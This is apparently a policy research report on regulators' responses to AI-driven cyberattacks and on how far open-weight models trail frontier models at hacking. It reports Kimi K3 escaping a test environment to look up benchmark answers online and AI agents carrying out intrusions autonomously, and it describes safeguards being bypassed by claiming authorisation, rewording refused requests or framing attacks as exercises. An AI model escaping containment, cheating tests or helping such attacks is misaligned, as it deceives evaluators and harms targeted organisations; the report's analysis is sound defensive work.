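Government agencies keep much of their data on computers owned by cloud companies. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for government use, was already planning to replace its monthly vulnerability scans with rules based on exposure and risk. It had asked for comments in August 2025 and run a trial from February to May 2026. Cloud companies were due to adopt the new rules by 1 June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028.

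Six days after CISA's directive, FedRAMP brought the adoption date forward by almost six months, to 7 December 2026. Companies that miss it can keep their approval until 7 March 2027 if they follow a corrective plan, and FedRAMP will notify every agency that they are on one. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the approval. The grace period now ends about ten months earlier than planned.

FedRAMP's rules are stricter than CISA's in that a cloud company must assume attackers can automate an exploit unless it has evidence that they cannot. But the company has more freedom in how it responds. Instead of installing a particular fix, it may reduce the danger in another way, such as by making the flaw unreachable from the internet.

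How the directive applies to contractors is less clear. It covers systems they run on an agency's behalf, but they have to comply only if their contracts require it. IANS Research reads the directive as covering a contractor's own systems if they process federal data, but not every device in the contractor's back office. For cloud services without FedRAMP approval, each agency has to deal with the provider directly. IANS Research calls the burden on agencies "unusually onerous", since FedRAMP is largely meant to spare them this kind of work.

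Agencies have no common deadline for changing their contracts, so a contractor may have to meet the three-day limit for one agency but not another. Wiley worries that people will mistake CISA's deadlines for a schedule that every organisation should follow. IANS Research expects something close to that, with insurers writing parts of the directive into cyber insurance policies.

### Financial supervisors

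Bank supervisors can demand action under powers they already have, without first amending a regulation. The European Central Bank (ECB) did so on 7 July, when it wrote to large eurozone lenders and gave them until the end of October to submit comprehensive plans for dealing with AI-driven cyber risk. The law firm Ropes & Gray called this the most prescriptive response yet from a major central bank. The deadline applies only to the plans, though, and carrying them out may take years.

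In the same month the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's whole financial system, raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk to "severe". This warning places no duty on any bank. New York's financial regulator also sent letters about frontier AI, which imposed no new requirements. Ropes & Gray noted that the regulator's examiners have in the past paid attention to whether firms followed such letters, so a New York bank would be unwise to ignore them.

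British authorities took a similar approach. The FCA, which regulates financial firms' conduct, joined the Bank of England and the Treasury in a statement telling firms to consider automated, AI-enabled defences that can match the speed of AI-driven attacks. For advice on recovering from an attack, the authorities referred firms to practices they had published in October 2025, six months before the Mythos announcement.

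### What happened to the general standards

CISA's directive drew on older documents. It took its definition of "remediation" partly from Revision 5 of NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, published in 2020. It referred agencies to SP 800-86, a NIST guide from 2006, for forensic triage.

An old standard can still be usable if it leaves the details to someone else. SP 800-53 requires an organisation to install security updates within a period that the organisation defines. CISA could therefore shorten the period for federal agencies without NIST revising the standard. The next table compares how several standards and laws treat repair speed.

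| Document | Date | How fast flaws must be fixed |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, Revision 5 | September 2020 | Within a period the organisation sets |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | October 2022 | No fixed period; the organisation takes "appropriate measures" |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | June 2024 | One month for critical flaws |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | October 2024 | Manufacturers must act "without delay" |
| Directive 26-04 | June 2026 | Three days to the next major upgrade |

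PCI DSS, the payment card standard, is the most easily outdated by a change in attackers' speed because it sets a specific time limit of one month for fixing a critical flaw. A shop can meet that limit while taking ten times as long as CISA allows an agency for the most dangerous flaws. Vaguer standards and rules avoid this problem, but they let an organisation set itself a long limit.

EU law is also flexible but imprecise. NIS 2, a 2022 directive on cybersecurity in critical sectors, requires measures that take account of the "state-of-the-art", so the duty becomes more demanding as attackers and defensive tools improve, without any amendment. Ropes & Gray expects something similar in Britain, where data protection law requires "appropriate" security. But neither law specifies how many days a company has to adapt, and the company may find out only when a regulator investigates a break-in.

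On 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act began requiring manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws in their products within 24 hours of learning of them. Lawmakers had set that date in 2024, so the requirement was well timed but was not a response to Mythos.

NIST had also started work on AI before April. In August 2025 it proposed control overlays, which select and adapt SP 800-53 controls to protect AI systems, but these mainly cover attacks on AI rather than attacks that use it. The Cyber AI Profile, which applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI, is more relevant. Its preliminary draft of December 2025, almost four months before the Mythos announcement, already had a section on resisting AI-enabled attacks. The profile helps organisations set priorities, but it is voluntary and has no repair deadlines like CISA's.

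NIST can amend SP 800-53 quickly when it has to. In June 2025 an executive order required it to add guidance on deploying software updates safely, and NIST published the changes 82 days later, in August. This was a small addition to an existing edition. A full revision takes far longer, and seven years passed between Revisions 4 and 5.

Congress has been slower than CISA. On the day of the directive, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make CISA update the cybersecurity plans for all 16 critical infrastructure sectors, Nextgov/FCW reported. Even if the bill passed, CISA would have to write the plans.

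The responses divide by how much they oblige anyone to do.

| Type of response | Earliest example after 7 April | Days to publication | Days to the main deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Statement by the NCSC's head | 8 | None |
| Non-binding guidance | Singapore's advisory | 8 | None |
| Binding order setting repair deadlines | Directive 26-04 | 64 | 244 |
| Supervisor's demand | ECB letter | 91 | 207 |
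| Revised rules already in draft | FedRAMP's rules for cloud services | 70, for the new date | 244 |

A new edition of a general standard would take much longer at the usual pace. If NIST and ISO/IEC had both decided on 7 April to revise a document, and the work took as long as the typical durations measured earlier, NIST would publish its final text in about April 2028 and ISO/IEC would publish its standard at the end of that year. An EU harmonised standard begun on the same day would be ready in 2032. Organisations would then usually get a transition period.

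## How far open-weight models trail the frontier on cyber tasks

Most estimates put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. Seven months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, anyone could download an open-weight model that matched Mythos Preview's successor on one set of government tests. A general standard begun on the day of the announcement would not be ready until long after that.

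### How to calculate the lag

Testers measure how far an open-weight model trails the frontier by finding the first closed model that did at least as well on the same tests and counting the months between the two releases. The Chinese developer Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On AISI's short hacking tasks, it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag that Clark (2026) puts at 4.3 months in *Import AI 465*. On a long simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of just under seven months.

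AISI's headline figure of "4 to 7 months" combines these two results, so the range is one model's lag on two kinds of test, not a margin of error around a single number.

The measured lag also depends on the date the count ends. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with earlier closed models on an index of general ability, not hacking. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. The first figure is how long that level of ability took to become downloadable, and the second is how old the best downloadable ability was on 3 December. A lag counted the second way grows every day until the next strong open-weight release. Published estimates use both methods, often without pointing out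 the difference.

### AISI's study of July 2026

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is the most detailed public measurement of this gap. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro because each may have been the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks when it came out.

The study's 70 short tasks cover skills such as finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, breaking cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI graded them by the experience a person would need. Someone with a technical background but little security knowledge could usually solve 18 of them. Another 25 require about one to three years of security experience, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require ten years or more. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of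 words) per attempt.

GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four difficulty levels. V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

For the longer test, AISI used a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

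GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking ability even when new. V4-Pro therefore trailed the frontier by at least seven months on this range, so the headline figure applies to GLM-5.2, the better of the two open-weight models.

AISI cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it cannot keep a long plan going. The difference would matter in a real attack, because a person supervising the model could probably help with planning even without much technical skill.

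The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run.

| What was compared | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token run on the range | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| The same | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| The same | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

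An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would help on a task the model sometimes completes, but not on one where it gets stuck at the same step every time. This estimate uses the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has only a few ranges. The ranges also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It warned that the result could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. AISI found that the safeguards on recent open-weight models barely hindered its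 tests.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart, also assessed GLM-5.2. CAISI judged that it probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. This fits AISI's result, because closed models had improved since February and a model that had caught up with Opus 4.6 was still well behind the newest ones.

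### Estimates from July to December

On 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights of Kimi K3, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) released a joint assessment of the model. It included ExploitBench, a public set of 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Models get partial credit for each stage of building an exploit, from triggering the flaw to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

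On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

The two institutes did not convert these results into months. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April, and Kimi K3 completed it between three and four months later. That lag understates the gap, because the best closed models finished the range in six or seven of their ten attempts. One success in ten may be enough for a criminal who can try many targets, but someone attacking one particular company would care more about reliability, where Kimi K3 was further behind.

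In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 6-7 months behind on its index of cyber benchmarks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) identifies Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model, and *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives its score as 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had passed 160 in April, with scores of 162 and 165. The leading closed models in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 171.

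Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months covers the time from those spring releases to October, not to the release of GLM-5.3. The model was already in use by 21 August, when *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) discussed what it could do. If its weights were public by then, GLM-5.3 was released at most four and a half months after Mythos Preview, or about five after GPT-5.4. That lag would agree with AISI's figure for short tasks, whereas Epoch AI's published estimate looks longer.

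The latest comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December. AISI used three new ranges with stronger security than its earlier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, though neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were published on 4 November, a lag of 4.9 months.

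Jie Tang of Z.ai forecast that a Chinese model would match Mythos by the end of the year. On these ranges, one did so in time, but it came from a competitor of Z.ai.

The table lists the estimates, along with two measures of general ability for comparison. Where the dates allow, it gives the lag from the frontier model's release to the open-weight model's release.

| Who measured, and when | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Kind of test | Lag in months |
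|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Several, released January to September | Not stated | Internal cyber tests | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 70 short tasks | 4.3 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Range | Just under 7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 70 short tasks | 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Below Sonnet 4.5 | Range | At least 7 |
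| UK AISI / CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Mythos Preview, for a single completion only | Range | 3 to 4; longer for reliable completion |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | Index of about fifteen benchmarks | 6 to 7 in October; about 4 to 5 at release |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | Three new ranges | 4.9 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models since January | Leading models | General ability | 4 on average |
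| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Fable 5.1 | General ability | 2.1 |

### Why the estimates differ

Easy tests can understate the gap between models because both solve nearly everything. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, two closed models attempted short challenges in simulated network attacks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time and the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 94% of the time, which suggests a small improvement. But in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved a much harder cyber range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. An open-weight model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore look almost level with the frontier on the short challenges but far behind on the range.

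The lag has also tended to be longer on long attacks than on short tasks, as it was for both models in AISI's July study. A single mistake can end a long attack, so small differences in reliability add up over many steps. If one model completes each of 32 independent steps 99% of the time and another 95% of the time, the first finishes the whole chain in 72% of attempts and the second in 19%.

Cloutier and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to judge all past models by one set of tests, because each benchmark reflects the era in which it was made. Using newer tests for newer models avoids this problem but makes trends harder to interpret. AISI moved from The Last Ones to three new ranges between July and December, so its two results show the lag at two dates but are not one consistent measurement over time.

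A small error in matching open-weight models to frontier models can change the estimated lag by months. Mythos 5 was only modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to its partners on 7 April. If Kimi K3.1 Pro belongs just above Mythos Preview rather than level with Mythos 5, its lag is closer to 6.9 months than 4.9. Mantell and Stewart warn that some models' scores on the Epoch AI index come from only a few tests.

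Public benchmarks tend to favour newer models, because the tasks or their solutions may have been in the training data. A model may also look up the answers during the test. Constantin (2026) recounts in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 escaped a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. Either problem would inflate an open-weight model's score and make its lag look shorter than it is. Private tests such as AISI's reduce this risk, but outsiders cannot check them as easily.

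Scores also depend on how much effort testers put into each model. Closed models have usually been tested more carefully and with better tools, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 ran the American models with their safeguards switched off so that refusals would not lower their scores. AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens might have held some models back more than others. To check, AISI repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and all 96 of its tasks, and matched each open-weight model with the same closed ones as before.

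The two institutes ran only a selection of cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. They had to estimate its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate is less certain than those for the other models.

The choice of release date makes a smaller difference. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Using the announcement date instead of the later one shortens the lag behind Mythos 5 from 4.9 months to 4.5. The later date is better for judging when the ability could no longer be withdrawn.

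The starting date is a bigger problem, since developers have frontier models before they release them. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model qualifies for that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Anyone going by public releases at that time would have taken a weaker model, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, as OpenAI's best. Lags based on release dates therefore understate how long an ability has existed. They are still the right figures for most defenders, who cannot use a model before its developer gives them access.

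### When a developer holds back hacking skills

Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about two months behind the frontier on general ability but almost five months behind on AISI's cyber ranges. The two figures come from different tests, so the difference may not mean much, but Moonshot did try to widen it by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data. It did this so that its release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do.

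Constantin reports that on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The cuts worked, but they removed only a small part of the improvement since Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3%.

That improvement took about three months. Moonshot AI describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, the later stage in which developers train an existing model on specific kinds of work, so the company did not have to build a new model from scratch. Much of the extra training was on coding and other long tasks. As with Mythos Preview, the hacking ability seems to have come largely from general improvements, which would explain why filtering out attack material had a limited effect.

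The diffusion lag depends on the most capable open-weight model, so it gets longer only if every leading developer holds back. By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the same tasks, more than the released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### How fast the frontier moves

A five-month lag is more serious when the frontier is advancing quickly, because each open-weight release then brings a larger increase in ability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures this speed with time horizons. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its short tasks, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

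In November 2025, AISI estimated that the frontier time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The tasks models can handle become about 2.8 times as long in a year at the earlier rate and almost six times as long at the later one.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not say whether this was a faster trend or a single jump, partly because its tests were nearly too easy for the models. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

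The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. But the trend before Mythos Preview does not depend on any single model. Leaving any one out still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software tasks, using results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The similarity suggests that hacking ability has been growing along with programming ability.

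### How large a jump Mythos Preview was

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June, after sceptics had accused Anthropic of exaggerating. It reached different conclusions about the model's ability to build exploits and its ability to find flaws.

The lead of about seven months over the trend since early 2025 was in exploit building. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for that lead was 3 to 13 months, so the lead was almost certainly real, but its size is uncertain. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of one to five months.

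Some of the sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was indeed close to it. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Many of the benchmarks available at the time were also too easy to separate the models. Harder ones such as ExploitBench later showed a large gap.

After a jump like this, forecasts based on past trends give dates that are too late. Extending the earlier trend would have put a closed model as good as Mythos Preview in about November 2026, and adding a lag of four to seven months would have put a comparable open-weight model between March and June 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November 2026. The two forecasts use different tests, so the comparison is rough, but the open-weight release probably came several months earlier than the trend implied.

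The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Epoch AI found that serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. The increase suggests a much better model, but Anthropic's usage credits also paid for far more searching than before, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws in a search that large.

Curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, was a better test because its maintainers had already searched the code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Other users valued it mainly for raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious, which saves people time.

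The lags in the table mostly describe building exploits and carrying out attacks, because Epoch AI found no public benchmark that could still separate the best models on finding flaws in source code. The lag for finding flaws may be shorter. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This suggests that attackers could do part of the work with models they already had. It does not show that those models could replace Mythos Preview, because recognising a known flaw is easier than finding a new one in millions of lines of code.

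### Whether the gap is narrowing

AISI's results suggest that the gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026 and has been roughly steady since. AISI estimated a gap of 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025, and 4–7 months in July 2026. In December, it wrote that the gap "has broadly held". The narrowing is less certain than the later stability, because AISI never published the 2025 tests in full. For general ability, Epoch AI reported an average lag of around three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, which shows no narrowing.

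A shorter lag in months also doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability, because the frontier may be moving faster. If the time horizon doubles every *T* months, a model that trails by *L* months can handle tasks 2^(−*L*/*T*) times as long as the frontier model can. The next table applies this formula to AISI's figures, assuming that open-weight models follow the same curve as closed ones, only later.

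| Lag | Doubling time | Length of tasks the open-weight model can handle, compared with the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 10 months, in 2025 | 8 months | 42% to 59% |
| 6 to 10 months, in 2025 | 4.7 months | 23% to 41% |
| 4 to 7 months, in July 2026 | 4.7 months | 36% to 55% |

Open-weight models clearly narrowed the gap if we assume a doubling time of 4.7 months throughout, but not if we use the older doubling time for 2025, in which case they may have lost a little ground. The 4.7-month assumption is better because AISI calculated that figure from data going back to late 2024. Neither calculation includes the jump in April 2026, which took the newest closed models well above the curve. GLM-5.2 was only four to seven months behind in July, yet it averaged 11 steps on The Last Ones while the best closed models averaged 28.5.

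By the time Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5, the frontier had moved ahead again. Two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, the hardest range AISI had built. AISI gave it stronger security controls than The Last Ones and did not plant a route for the attacker to find. Outside testers had access to one of the two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra, by 23 October. If no open-weight model has solved Zero Energy by June 2027, the lag on hard ranges will have grown to more than seven months.

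## How long attackers and defenders take to act

Even after an open-weight model catches up with a closed one, an attacker still has to find a flaw, build an exploit and reach a target that has the flaw. A defender has to obtain a fix and install it on every affected machine, whatever the rules require. In the most recent measurements, attackers needed hours or days, while defenders typically needed more than a month.

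### From a published fix to a working exploit

Mozilla adds security fixes to Firefox's public source code before it ships them to users, and describes them there as ordinary improvements. Until the next release, every copy of the browser still has the flaws those fixes address, so even people who install each update on the first day go through a patch gap.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (2026), Ament, Edelman and Barry of Epoch AI tested whether Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 could exploit that gap. They imitated an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. Z.ai had announced the model on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

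According to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, the researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and all the information that was public on that version's release day. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, then gave it no further help. It had to identify which changes concerned security and choose which flaws to exploit.

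The task was to build a web page that reads a file from a visitor's computer and sends it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

Firefox now ships an update every week. A fix added to the public code just after one release may not ship for seven days, so an attacker who needs 12 to 48 hours to build an exploit would have at least five days left to use it.

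The $1,000 figure excludes most of the experiment's cost. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including preliminary tests and work on a realistic offline environment, and the six successful attacks account for about $6,000 of that. A criminal might not need the same environment but would have to pay for some failed attempts.

To attack the most recent versions of Firefox, GLM-5.3 needed both the published fixes and a separate, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's other protections. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. The fix should make attacks of this kind harder. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed, although Epoch AI spent around $100,000 on those too. The researchers thought a stronger open-weight model or better prompts might still succeed.

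Xiao and colleagues had found earlier in the year that Mythos Preview could build working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. GLM-5.3 could pick the most promising fix in each version, so its six out of six does not show that it is the better model. But an attacker could now do this work with a model that is free to download instead of a restricted one.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. They presented the experiment to the model as a security exercise, and none of the companies hosting GLM-5.3 blocked it. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch AI's experience is consistent with their findings.

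### How soon attacks follow disclosure

According to the policy group Aspen Digital, the Zero Day Clock dashboard puts the average time between the disclosure of a vulnerability and its first known exploitation at under one day. This means that when attackers exploit a flaw, they often start before most organisations could have installed a fix. It doesn't mean that they will exploit a typical new flaw within a day, because the average covers only flaws that attackers did exploit, and they never use most flaws. If the average also includes zero-days, which attackers exploit before anyone discloses them, these pull it down.

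Attackers were already getting faster before Mythos Preview. ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) summarises the annual breach report of the American telecoms company Verizon, and says attackers can now compromise systems within hours instead of months. The incidents in Verizon's report date from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026).

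ThaiCERT's headline also attributes 31% of breaches to AI-assisted attacks. In Positive Technologies' summary, 31% is the share of breaches that began with the exploitation of a vulnerability, whether or not the attackers used AI. This was the first time that exploitation was the most common way in.

Single incidents give better evidence of AI's speed. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported what Aspen Digital calls the first documented ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. During the attack, the agent rewrote its exploit code in 31 seconds without human direction.

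### Attacks in autumn 2026

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs, written for security testers, direct an AI model through an attack. Artex attracted the most attention. The FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it, and an attacker reportedly used it to break into the European Commission's systems in October.

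The NCSC can see incidents that companies never make public, but the phrase "a marked rise" gives no number of incidents. Three weeks earlier, the agency's officials had been more cautious, saying that the number of vulnerabilities being found was surging but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both statements can be true if some attackers had switched from manual methods to AI. The evidence may also have become clearer in November as victims finished their investigations.

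The next table uses counts published by Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission. *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) summarises the reports that businesses sent the regulator about leaks caused by unauthorised access.

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Leaks affecting over 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
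| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The daily rate in early October was five times September's. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 1,256 reports for the previous fiscal year, or about 3.4 a day.

These figures count reports, not break-ins, and when a company pays another firm to handle its data, both may report the same incident. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that one attack on a Japanese marketing service in November led to breaches at about 2,200 companies. It also cites a private survey that counted only 237 breaches that month, 52 of them at providers of cloud services to businesses, compared with fewer than ten a month until the summer. So part of the surge in reports probably comes from attackers choosing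 suppliers with many customers. Duplicate reports are less likely to explain the whole increase in leaks affecting more than a million people, from 5 in September to 22 in about half of October.

AI does not appear in the regulator's table. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says AI tools powered many of the attacks, and the timing fits the NCSC's account. The Japanese figures are strong evidence that breaches increased, but weaker evidence that AI caused the increase.

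October also brought so many critical vulnerabilities that people began calling it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) names two of the most prominent, PHP2Shell and one in GitLab, a platform for storing and sharing code. He also mentions reports that the specialists who respond to break-ins were overstretched. That month, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities.

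More disclosures don't necessarily mean more attacks, since defenders find and report many of these flaws. A few weeks before the wave, Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been open-weight from the start. GLM-5.3 had by then been downloadable for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. At the end of October he still mostly held this view, but was "nervous about it" and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

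He mainly argues that an exploit is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, the attacker must also get people to visit the malicious page. Xiao and colleagues similarly argue that attackers must find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But they add that building the exploit used to be the step that depended most on scarce experts.

### Whether attackers need new flaws

Criminals choose whichever method is easiest. In September, the security analyst Sanabria (2026) argued in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that opportunistic attackers rarely need zero-days because years-old flaws still work on plenty of systems. He had seen no increase in the use of zero-days.

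The autumn evidence supports him on this point. The NCSC found that attackers were not exploiting any new weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. It also found, in its annual report, that even state-sponsored groups often used flaws that already had patches.

Sanabria also expected criminals to adopt AI quickly if it became good enough to carry out an entire attack. Some now seem to be using it this way. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, which tracks dozens of groups that leave more and more decisions to AI agents. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked the agent to find a way in. After 90 minutes, the agent found and exploited a type of flaw that programmers have known how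 to prevent for decades.

AI therefore seems to have changed how much work an attack takes more than which flaws attackers use. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that there have always been far more vulnerable companies than trained attackers. Many companies were safe only because nobody had time to attack them. If an agent can do most of the work, an old flaw in an obscure system becomes worth exploiting.

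The diffusion lags measured earlier matter less for attacks on old flaws, because attackers can carry them out with a much weaker model. Loui said that some groups were doing well enough with older open models such as DeepSeek's. GLM-5.3's weights came out shortly before the NCSC's "marked rise", but this may be a coincidence.

### Getting the capability sooner

Attackers who can get access to a closed model do not have to wait for an open-weight one. The NCSC named illegal resellers of access to AI models as one of the two main sources of attackers' models, along with cheap open models. A reseller's customers can use any publicly sold model almost as soon as it is released.

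Some attackers don't need a reseller. Uren's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Investigators from OALABS Research obtained his working files and found that he often gave the models only vague instructions. He was careless enough to edit his own CV on a computer he was using for attacks.

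The hacker told the models that he had permission to test the systems. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got around this by rewording the request. Fasano and colleagues report that the techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 all failed against safeguarded Claude models, so newer safeguards may be better. But Uren points out that a legitimate security test and a crime can involve exactly the same requests and differ only in the user's intent, a problem that better filters will not solve.

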